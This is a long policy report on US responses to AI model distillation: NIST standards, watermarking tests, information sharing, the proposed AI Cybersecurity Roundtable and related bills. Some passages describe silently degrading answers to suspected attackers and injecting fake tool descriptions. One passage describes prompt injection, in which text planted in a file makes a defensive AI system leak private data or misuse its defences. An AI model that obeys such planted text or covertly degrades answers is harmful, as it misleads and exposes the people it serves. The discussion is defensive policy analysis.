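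It is unclear how sure the owner must be that a request is malicious before altering the answer. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the targets as "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the advisory's own summary mentions only "suspected" attempts. The difference matters because, in the first case in the table, a company that altered answers for every flagged account would mislead 11 honest customers for each attacker.

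Those customers would pay full price for a worse product and could not appeal, because they would not know that anything had happened. An engineer might spend days looking for a fault in her own software. A university group could publish test results for a version of the model that ordinary customers never use. The exception for researchers helps only those the company recognises, and it may not recognise a doctoral student with a personal account. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, now that the advice is public.

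The agencies' case for secrecy is that attackers will move to another account if an owner tells them it has downgraded theirs. The advisory describes systems that automatically switch routes when an owner blocks them. Supporters can also argue that a wrongly flagged customer loses little if the answer is still right. For example, someone who needed a tax calculation still gets the correct figure, although a developer who wanted to copy the reasoning gets less useful material.

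That argument is reasonable for changes in style but weaker for reductions in reasoning depth, since hard problems often need that depth. Secrecy may also fail against the attackers who matter most. The advisory itself reports that Chinese developers run sophisticated quality tests to detect countermeasures, whereas an ordinary business has no reason to look for them. Reinforcement learning undid only the milder forms of antidistillation sampling. If that holds more widely, changes gentle enough to be fair to honest customers will do little to stop a serious rival.

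A better approach would start with a measure the customer can see, such as a lower usage limit or a request for proof of identity. An honest business could comply or complain, but a reseller with thousands of accounts would find it expensive to do so for each one. The owner could reserve altered answers for accounts that other evidence ties to a known campaign, warn all customers in its terms that it may alter answers, and refund anyone it wrongly flags. This would still deceive some honest people, but far fewer.

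Companies already use defences against distillation without a standard. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. A NIST standard would therefore set limits on an existing practice.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can help prove distillation, though it does not stop it. The owner hides a pattern in its model's answers. A student model trained on those answers will pick up the pattern, and the owner can then look for it in a suspect model.

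Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to add a watermark, a secret association between a trigger and a phrase, to 10% of a teacher's traces. A student that trained on the traces learned to respond to the trigger with the phrase, and the researchers could check for this by asking the student a few questions. They compared their method with four earlier ones, running 100 trials of each. The table shows the results with 20 questions per trial. A false alarm means that the test found a watermark in a model that had never trained on the teacher's answers. Without a watermark, the teacher's accuracy was 88.8%.

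| Where the watermark is | Teacher's accuracy | Found in 8-billion-parameter student | Found in 3-billion-parameter student | False alarms, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped into the text | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A secret signal in the word probabilities | 69.0% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| A bias towards chosen words | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Messages inserted into the text | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 2% |
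| Associations added by rewriting | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 2% |

The synonym method found a watermark in every model, including those that had none, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. The rewriting method did much better, and its watermark survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student model worse at mathematics. With only five questions, however, the method found the watermark in the smaller Llama student 55% of the time.

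A false-alarm rate of 2% is low for a laboratory test but high for an accusation against a foreign company. An investigator who tested 500 unrelated models at that rate would expect to accuse 10 wrongly. A test that made no errors in 100 trials could still have an error rate of 1 or 2%.

A genuine match may also point to the wrong developer, because watermarks can probably pass through several generations of models. If a Kimi model carried a watermark from Claude, a start-up's model trained on Kimi's answers might inherit it. The test would show that some of the data originally came from Claude, but not who took it. NIST's director would also need account records or other evidence before using a match to designate an entity of concern.

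Hiding a model's reasoning also makes watermarking harder. Ma and colleagues put their watermark in the reasoning traces, which most closed models no longer show. A company that returns only summaries would have to put the watermark in the summary or the answer, where there is less text to hide it in and customers are more likely to notice something odd.

Fingerprints are a related technique for identifying a model itself. A developer that publishes its weights under a restrictive licence can build in a mark that lets the developer recognise the model if someone modifies it without permission. Fingerprints are of little use against distillation, because the attacker never has the original weights.

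### Sharing signals between companies

A developer that divides a distillation campaign among Claude, GPT and Gemini may look unremarkable to each model's owner. The campaign could become obvious if the owners compared payment details, network addresses and repeated prompts. Anthropic used other companies' reports of similar activity to help identify the developers it accused in February. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the White House also planned to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

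Public evidence of how well this works is limited to such examples. SecureWorld observes that competing AI companies have no established way to exchange information on the scale the agencies want, and that the advisory does not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. Antitrust law may also limit what rivals can tell one another.

Sharing can spread mistakes as easily as good evidence. Suppose three companies serve the same 10 million customers and each wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If every company blocks anyone whom another has flagged, up to 30,000 honest customers could lose access to all three models. If the companies block an account only when at least two of them have flagged it independently, the number could fall to about 30, though in practice it would be higher because an unusual but honest business is likely to look suspicious to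 all of them. The stricter rule would also miss attackers who concentrate on a single model.

NIST could fairly quickly adapt its 2016 guide to sharing cyber threat information to cover distillation attacks. The new version could set out what a report should contain, how the sender should state its confidence, when the report expires and how a wrongly named customer can have it corrected. It could also discourage companies from sharing the text of customers' conversations when a description of the repeated pattern would be enough.

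### What is ready for a standard

NIST could already recommend graded identity checks, usage limits and a common format for sharing signals. These are ordinary security measures that companies can adapt to AI, and their weaknesses are well understood. NIST could also require any company that claims to follow the standard to measure its false alarms and offer an appeal. Maldonado also wants NIST standards for forensic attribution, but watermarks are not yet reliable enough to support them without other evidence.

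NIST should standardise the tests for altered answers and watermarks before it recommends any particular method. Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should specify how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and which API features are available. They would repeat the test whenever the API changes. The findings of Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the tests should also measure the student again after reinforcement learning. The tests do not need to use a frontier model, but they should include students larger than 3 billion parameters and tasks other than mathematics, especially the programming work that the reported campaigns targeted most heavily.

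## How NIST would write the standards and why companies might follow them

NIST usually starts by asking the public what its guidance should cover, through a request for information or a concept paper. It then holds workshops, writes a draft and takes comments, typically for one to three months. It revises the text, sometimes through two or three drafts. NIST also revises final versions. It has updated its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, twice since publishing it in 2014.

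### From first request to final text

The Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, shows how long this can take. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop and working sessions, and released a preliminary draft on 16 December. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* (2025) gave the public 45 days to comment and described the next version as the final one. In January 2026, nearly a year after the concept paper, the roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) listed another public draft, a third workshop and possibly a further draft before the final text.

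The table compares the profile with four other NIST documents.

| Guidance | First public step | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | Request for information, February 2013 | October 2013 | February 2014, after 12 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023, after 18 months |
| Guidelines on misuse of AI models (AI 800-1) | The draft itself | July 2024 | Still a draft in January 2026 |
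| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | December 2025 | Still a draft in January 2026 |
| Key practices for AI incidents | Workshop, May 2026 | Apparently none | October 2026, after five months |

Both finished frameworks had deadlines. President Obama's order gave NIST a year for the first, and Congress gave it two years for the second. NIST began the misuse guidelines under an order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and they were still unfinished a year later. Johnson reports no deadline in the AI Cyber Defense Act, which may matter more than what the bill requires the standards to contain.

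The last row is the exception. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful AI agents. They range from limiting an agent's network access to notifying the government when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. NIST had discussed the subject with more than 400 people at a workshop on 14 May, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The practices came out before 2 November, when NIST announced its report on the workshop.

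The three agencies saved time by building on existing NIST guidance. Many of the practices cite a specific item in the Cybersecurity Framework. The agencies also labelled the document version 1.0 and left hard problems for later, such as how to score an incident's severity.

NIST could write about distillation attacks in the same way, and it has good reason to hurry. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and NIST took as long as it did to write the AI Risk Management Framework, the standards would not appear until the second half of 2028.

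But skipping the public draft would be riskier for standards on distillation than it was for those on incidents. The October practices mostly concern what AI companies do inside their own systems, whereas defences against distillation also affect customers, who are unlikely to be included when NIST consults AI companies and intelligence agencies. NIST could reasonably publish a quick first version covering identity checks and information-sharing, and hold a full round of public comment on anything about altered answers.

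### The centre that would probably do the work

NIST's centre for advanced AI would probably lead the work on the standards. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, includes developing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and assessing foreign models. By January 2026 it had completed 14 voluntary pre-release tests of American models and evaluated at least nine Chinese models. It had also found security flaws in the products of three leading American AI companies, and the companies fixed them.

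The centre would need help from NIST's cybersecurity staff, who wrote the catalogue that defines model extraction and run the Cyber AI Profile. The centre knows the frontier companies and their models, but the cybersecurity staff have more experience turning technical disputes into guidance that ordinary companies can use.

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and on resisting foreign regulation. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

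NIST has not explained the second change, but it very likely follows from an order Trump signed on 29 September. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. NIST updated its AI topic page the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. The October key practices use the centre's new name. The order did not give the centre any new powers.

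For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, according to Roll Call. NIST's page on the centre does not list how many staff it has.

The centre also has a weak legal basis, because Lutnick created CAISI by directive and no statute establishes it. A later secretary could close it or give it other work. NIST's own authority is stronger. The National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, already directs NIST to support voluntary AI standards, so it could start work on distillation now, without either of the bills before Congress.

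### What H.R. 9363 would change

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors (U.S. Congress, 2026). The Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. It had not reached the House floor by mid-September and faces the same January deadline as the AI Cyber Defense Act.

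The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would put the centre into law for five years and authorise $20 million a year, twice its 2026 maximum. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher figure. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help it compete for staff, though frontier companies can still pay far more.

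The centre would have to evaluate and improve security measures against model extraction and six other threats. Under NIST's current definition of model extraction, that duty would not cover most distillation. However, the centre would also support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards on AI security and any other matter its director considers appropriate. The director could therefore start work on standards against distillation attacks under H.R. 9363 alone.

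Two other provisions of the bill would improve such standards. Information that companies gave the centre would be exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate them. These protections matter because the evidence on distillation campaigns consists largely of private account records. The centre would also have to assess whether companies were adopting its guidance and, if not, what stopped them. Johnson mentions neither provision in the AI Cyber Defense Act.

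H.R. 9363 would thus make possible, but not require, much of the AI Cyber Defense Act's work on distillation. A director with 15 experts and seven threats to cover might put distillation last. The AI Cyber Defense Act would require NIST to define the attack and write the standards. It would also add the Roundtable and the power to designate entities of concern, both of which H.R. 9363 lacks. If Congress passed only one of the two bills, the money and the protection for company data in H.R. 9363 would probably do more for a distillation standard than an instruction to write one with no reported funding.

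Other bills would also establish the centre in law. The *American Leadership in AI Act* devotes a subtitle to it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the centre certify independent auditors to check whether AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue comply with the act's transparency rules. This system would be much stricter than voluntary guidance.

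### How voluntary guidance gains force

Government purchasing is the most reliable way to get companies to follow NIST standards. In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The Pentagon wrote the requirements into contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. Many suppliers signed without meeting them. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110, but an outside consultant later put the score at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims. The Pentagon began phasing in a certification programme that November, ten years after NIST published the requirements.

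The government has started to build similar links for AI. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports that the defence act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set a security policy for its AI systems and a framework of physical and cyber security standards. NIST has also announced that CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of models for USAi, a platform through which federal employees use AI. The Pentagon or the GSA could ask suppliers to follow a distillation standard. This would give the government some leverage, but a company could comply for its government service and leave its public API, which the attackers use, unchanged.

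Private contracts could extend the standards to cloud platforms and resellers, where the standards matter more. A model's owner could require all of these companies to check customers' identities as NIST recommends, and stop supplying those that refused. Resellers have little reason to check identities unprompted, since they earn money from each request and lose nothing if somebody copies the model.

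Congress can also write NIST's text into law by reference, as a draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) would do with the agency's catalogue of attacks. Some states have done something similar. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that reasonably follows the Cybersecurity Framework or another recognised standard has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a comparable defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

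Even without such a law, a court may treat published guidance as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless. A company that ignored a NIST standard could find it harder to argue that no one expected it to do more.

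Liability would give companies less reason to guard against distillation than against data breaches, though. Customers whose records are stolen may sue the company that held them, but the main victim of distillation is the model's owner, the same company that would be liable. Shareholders might sue, or perhaps someone harmed by a distilled copy without safeguards, but either would struggle to prove that a missing identity check caused the loss. Insurance is also a weaker incentive here. Insurers can ask about security controls before they sell a policy, but cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of a company's own intellectual property, so insurers have little money at stake if a customer's model is distilled.

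### Evidence from the Cybersecurity Framework

The framework is NIST's best-known voluntary guidance, but nobody knows exactly how many companies follow it. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used it in 2015 and projected 50% by 2020. NIST originally wrote it for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. In February 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only three of those sectors. They had taken first steps towards measuring it in four others and none in the remaining nine.

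A company that "uses" the framework may have rebuilt its security programme around it, or may only mention it in a slide for the board. Federal agencies' adoption is not evidence that a voluntary standard works, because Trump ordered them to use the framework in 2017.

NIST would find it easier to track adoption of a distillation standard, because only a few American companies run frontier models and most already work with the centre. Their voluntary testing agreements suggest that they would at least take part. The many resellers and cloud services would be harder to track, and their cooperation is less certain.

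### Whether voluntary standards are worth having

The usual case for voluntary standards is that they are quick, draw on industry's knowledge and can change with the threat. NIST has been quick only when somebody set a deadline or the agency took a short cut. The argument about industry's knowledge is more convincing, because companies hold nearly all the data on distillation attacks and will probably share more of it with an agency that cannot fine them. NIST can also revise guidance without waiting for Congress, which is useful when a single experiment can undermine a common defence, but it left almost six years between the last two versions of the Cybersecurity Framework.

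Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need little encouragement to defend against distillation. It helps their competitors, they understand their own traffic far better than NIST does, and they were defending themselves before the bill existed. This is less true of resellers, and of smaller developers that cannot afford a team to study fraudulent accounts. The big companies do have weak incentives to avoid suspending customers wrongly, since they lose little when it happens, and a standard could press them to take more care.

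Companies also cannot easily solve a shared problem alone. Developers are the first to spot these attacks, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, but legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together. The bill would give them a legal defence for doing so, which a NIST standard could not.

The largest companies might shape the standard to suit themselves. In *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute reviewed responses to a NIST request for information on securing AI agents. It warned that compliance costs fall harder on small firms, though it did not think this was a major problem yet. Only one respondent, a trade group for app developers, had raised the point directly. The risk may be greater with distillation, because frontier companies benefit commercially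 from a broad definition that discourages customers from building rival models. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, has told Congress that it supports more work on cyber practices and standards.

Some officials would prefer a different system. Sens. Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration in October to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The White House has considered leaving more to industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could discipline its members, which NIST cannot do, but resellers and universities might have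 no say in its rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that published defences help attackers. NIST has published encryption methods for decades without weakening them, because their security depends on a secret key, not a secret method. Detecting a distillation campaign is more like detecting money laundering. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split deposits to stay under that limit because so many people were doing it. A Chinese developer that read a NIST threshold for suspicious accounts could split its queries in the same way, and American prosecutors would have little chance of reaching it.

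NIST can avoid some of this by leaving such thresholds out of the text or putting them in a restricted annex. CAISI gave the intelligence agencies a separate annex on national security when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. But an annex to the standard would have to reach dozens of companies to be useful, and sharing it more widely would make a leak more likely. The NSA, CISA and FBI already listed many of the warning signs in a September advisory, so a careful standard would probably teach experienced attackers little. It could teach more to newcomers, who may not have read the advisory or learned from having their accounts banned.

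## The AI Cybersecurity Roundtable and the defence of critical infrastructure

The standards against distillation would be for companies that own or resell AI models. The Roundtable would write for operators of critical infrastructure, on how to use AI to defend their own systems. A water utility, for example, has software that someone could break into but no frontier model to copy. Harrigan's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, lists the two aims separately in its title, "Protect American Innovation and Strengthen Cyber Defenses".

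### Members, duties and gaps

Johnson says the Roundtable would consist of governments and "AI industry stakeholders", and its one reported duty is to write voluntary standards. Harrigan's phrase "off-the-shelf set of standards" suggests that a utility could adopt them whole, without commissioning its own research. He also described them as best practices "as we know them all today", so the members would have to revise them often.

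Johnson doesn't report who would appoint the members, how many there would be or how they would settle disagreements. Neither he nor Harrigan mentions the operators who would use the standards. Cities own many water utilities, so some operators might join as government representatives. But about nine in ten of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people, and a town with two people running its plant can't easily spare one for meetings. Unless NIST reserves seats for small operators or their associations, it will hear mostly from large utilities and AI companies.

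Those AI companies would have a conflict of interest, because they sell the tools that the standards would cover. For example, they could recommend that every utility scan its software each week with a frontier model, which they sell, when disconnecting an old remote-access server might do more good and cost almost nothing. Harrigan wants independent security experts to balance the AI companies, but many security firms now sell AI tools too. NIST could reduce the problem by making members disclose what they sell. It could also write standards that specify a result, such as how quickly an operator closes a serious flaw, and let operators choose their tools.

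Public access would depend on the Roundtable's legal form. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public, publish their records and include a fair balance of views. It would probably apply if the Roundtable advised NIST on what to publish, but might not if the members wrote standards directly for operators. Congress can also exempt a group from the act. The act allows an agency to close part of a meeting, which NIST would need to do whenever members discussed an unfixed flaw. A group created by Congress also expires after two years under the act unless the law sets another term, so the Roundtable could have an end date even if the bill doesn't give one.

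NIST has already begun work on the same subject. Its Cyber AI Profile covers the use of AI for cyber defence, the security of AI systems, and protection against attackers who use AI. The Roundtable could save a year or more by starting from the profile and adding what it lacks for particular industries.

### Faster attacks and slow repairs

*After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, reports that by August 2026 attackers had targeted municipal water systems in New Jersey and others in at least a dozen states. These attacks alone do not justify AI standards, since utilities were being hacked long before AI could help. Gottheimer acknowledged this when he announced his bill, saying, "AI didn't create this threat, but it's accelerated it".

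The evidence for that acceleration is strong. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited unknown flaws in long-standing, essential software in the spring of 2026. Mythos later reportedly proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. Criminals and foreign governments have similar tools. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in November about a Chinese tool that automates much of an intrusion and that attackers had used dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States.

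Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) described a bipartisan letter in May about AI models that uncover flaws faster than companies and governments can patch them (change the software to remove them). In a letter of 17 November, Sens. Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months, even when the fixes exist.

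Finding flaws sooner does little to shorten that delay, and it can make things worse. Once a supplier releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to learn where the flaw was. Suppose AI cuts the time to find and fix a flaw from 30 days to one, but a utility still takes 60 days to install the patch. If AI also helps attackers use the patch to write an attack in a day instead of a month, the utility is exposed to that attack for about 59 days instead of 30.

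Patching in a hurry is also risky. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed a run of outages at banks, technology companies and airlines in November to the rush to patch flaws that AI scanners had found. He said some systems were "not coming back as expected". The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked, so Clayton's explanation may not fit all of them. But systems often fail to restart properly after a patch, and at a water plant such a failure can interrupt treatment.

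### From a flaw to a tested patch

Suppose a supplier sells a program that lets a water utility's staff adjust pumps from home. The supplier gives an AI agent the program's source code and a working copy on an isolated computer. The agent finds a function that accepts messages without checking their length. It sends the copy an overlong message to test whether this could overwrite part of the program's memory, and the copy crashes.

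Once the attack has confirmed that the flaw is real, the agent writes a patch that rejects overlong messages, then repeats the attack with several variations to see whether any still works. It also runs the supplier's ordinary tests to check that the patch doesn't block legitimate commands, such as the one to start a pump. An engineer reviews the change before the supplier releases it.

The utility then tries the patch on a spare controller. It installs the patch on the live system on a quiet night, with the old version ready to restore and staff on site who can run the pumps by hand. Until then, it can block connections from outside the plant. AI can help with this part too, for instance by listing every machine that runs the program, but the utility still needs a spare controller and night staff.

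A standard would be useful at each stage, though for different reasons.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What a standard could recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | The agent tests a live system and stops a pump | Testing only on isolated copies |
| Choosing what to fix first | Staff receive hundreds of reports and start with trivial ones | Ranking flaws by who can reach them and what equipment they affect |
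| Writing the patch | The patch misses a variation of the attack or adds a new flaw | Repeated attacks, ordinary tests and review by an engineer |
| Waiting to install it | An attacker gets in first | Temporary blocks and a time limit for each level of danger |
| Installing it | Equipment fails to restart | A trial on spare equipment, a saved old version and a plan for manual operation |

The first three stages already work well in controlled tests. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Models have become much better at this work since then.

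A water plant is a harder case because it may depend on a 20-year-old controller whose maker has closed, with no source code for an AI agent to read and no test suite to run. CSIS found that the best results in AI-enabled defence still came from controlled or pilot settings, and warned that some flaws will need patches made for a single system. It also cited experts who say that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. If that rate held for patches, a supplier that released 50 AI-generated patches without review would add about five flaws.

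Attackers can also turn a defensive AI system against its owner. CSIS describes attacks in which carefully worded text causes such a system to reveal private information or misuse its defences. An intruder could put that text in a file the system is likely to read. The Roundtable could recommend that an AI system start with permission only to read and report, and that nobody connect it to pumps or valves until it has worked safely on a copy. A small utility would struggle to work out these limits alone, and AI suppliers have a commercial reason to promise more automation than is safe.

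### Three other designs

The Roundtable is one of several proposals for bringing government and industry together on these problems.

| Proposal | Who decides | Money | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | Governments and AI companies, meeting at NIST | None reported | Voluntary standards, with no reported deadline |
| H.R. 10519 | The Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | $100 million for 2027 to 2031, if Congress appropriates it | AI tools and technical help for chosen operators |
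| Warner–Cruz telecom bill | A working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies | None reported | Voluntary practices within 18 months and optional certification |
| White House task force | Presidential appointees, with Clayton as chair | None reported | Coordination between the government, operators and AI companies |

Gottheimer's H.R. 10519, the other AI Cyber Defense Act, would give operators tools instead of guidance. Homeland Security would buy the AI, and operators would apply to use it to find and repair flaws in their systems, with help from CISA. Starks reported that nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority. The $100 million averages $20 million a year, which would give 500 operators $40,000 each per year, enough for regular scans and some expert help. Divided among all 50,000 community water systems, it would be $400 each per year, with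 nothing left for power companies or hospitals. The programme could therefore show what works, but it could not protect every small town.

CISA may also find it hard to provide the technical help. The Trump administration has cut the agency's funding significantly, Starks reported. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, considers its capabilities "intentionally diminished", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director recently announced a separate pilot for water utilities in Texas, in which companies donate their AI and security services. Critics object that the pilot has no significant budget, so the help could end whenever the companies lose interest.

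The telecom bill is closest to the Roundtable in design. Sen. Mark Warner and Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote it in response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into major phone companies and took data from presidential campaigns. Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that the bill's working group would sit within the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. The group would review its practices every two years or after a major incident. Independent assessors could certify companies that wanted proof of compliance.

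The Roundtable would benefit from copying the deadline and the review, neither of which appears in Johnson's account. Certification would be less suitable for small operators, who would have to pay an assessor as well as do the work. The telecom group has an easier task because it would write for one industry, in which a few large carriers have most of the customers, while the Roundtable would have to cover banks, dams and hospitals. A bank can usually restart a server overnight, but a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that a patient is using. A single set of standards would be either very general or wrong for some industries, so the Roundtable should probably write a short common text and separate guidance for each industry.

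President Trump announced the White House task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, and that CISA had no visible part in it. The omission is odd because CISA is the agency that works with infrastructure operators on cyber defence. The task force needs no legislation, so it could act long before Congress creates the Roundtable, but a later president could quickly abolish it.

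Cantwell and Rounds want the task force to do much of the Roundtable's job. In their November letter, they ask the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, NIST and CISA, and to set security standards for autonomous agents. They would put CISA in charge of getting defensive tools into banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies. They also propose a national contest to show how much AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and "effective protection". That time is a better measure than the number of flaws an AI system finds, because it includes the slow work of installing patches.

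If Congress created the Roundtable while the task force was still active, the same companies could end up discussing the same subject in both. The simplest division would have the task force settle priorities among federal agencies and the Roundtable write the technical guidance. NIST's staff have far more experience writing such guidance than a White House committee does.

### Whether small operators need standards

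Following a standard can cost a great deal. Gottheimer argues that many communities lack the money "to pay for AI tokens to do the patching they need". AI companies charge for each token, or piece of text, that a model processes. Staff are scarce too. A small-town utility that notices something wrong on its network may not know whom to call, he said in The Press Group's *Bipartisan push on cybersecurity action after new attacks*. His companion bill, the Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act, would set up a rapid-response service at CISA for small and midsize water and electric utilities.

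Past attacks support his view. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The targeted controllers came with the default password "1111", and the federal government had long advised changing default passwords. The following May, the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans, and that some still used default passwords. These utilities had guidance, and even legal duties, but had not carried them out. Witnesses at a June 2026 hearing also said that AI defences would work best if states and localities first improved basic security, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

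The objection is therefore mostly right about small operators, but money without guidance would create other problems. If CISA gave 500 utilities a powerful AI agent, somebody would have to decide which systems it could access, who approved its patches and what staff should do when a pump failed to restart. CISA could write those rules for its own pilot, but if the Roundtable wrote them, utilities outside the pilot could also use them, and the pilot would test whether they worked.

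Small operators may also benefit from standards written for their suppliers. Many rely on outside contractors and equipment suppliers, and one supplier may serve hundreds of towns. If that supplier tested its patches properly and shipped equipment without default passwords, all of those towns would be safer without hiring anyone. A town could require compliance with the standards in its next contract. The Roundtable would probably achieve more by writing for these suppliers than by sending more guidance to plants with very few staff.

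## How the bill compares with other US measures against distillation

The AI Cyber Defense Act would rely on guidance, while other US measures against distillation rely on diplomacy, penalties for foreign companies, or cooperation between American companies. Export controls on AI chips also matter, because a developer still needs hardware to train and run a distilled model.

### The White House memorandum

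The Trump administration set out its policy in NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes four commitments:

- Tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including who runs them and how.
- Help companies coordinate their defences.
- Work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation.
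- "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

NSTM-4 creates no offence and commits only the executive branch, so it has no legal trigger. The State Department reportedly acted on it the next day by sending Beijing a formal message and warning other governments. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI later supplied some of the promised information and advice.

The commitment to best practices largely overlaps with the AI Cyber Defense Act, but a later president could drop it without Congress, while the Act, if enacted, could be repealed only by another law.

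The memorandum is vague on accountability. IAPS pointed out that it includes no enforcement plan and doesn't specify which legal powers the administration would use. IAPS wanted the administration to consider using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, and a 2022 law that authorises sanctions for stealing trade secrets. The 2022 law would be difficult to use because a model's answers are probably not trade secrets. IAPS therefore proposed that Congress declare that distillation attacks are connected to trade secret theft.

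### Penalties for foreign developers

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would require the government to identify attackers and consider punishing them. Reps. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. It applies when an American closed model is the target of a "model extraction attack", a term that covers most distillation attacks. The original text made the State Department responsible for the initial assessment and a public list of attackers, but a committee amendment moved both tasks to the Commerce Department, which already had most of the others.

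The Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to determine which foreign parties had carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts, and whether any government had helped them. By day 210 it would report to Congress and publish best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. It would then update the report every year for three years, a period IAPS considers too short.

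Commerce would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". As introduced in the House, the bill limits this list to those who conducted or directed an attack in the past year. A reseller that only supplied accounts for an attack would not be listed, even though resellers depend more on their public reputation than covert attackers do.

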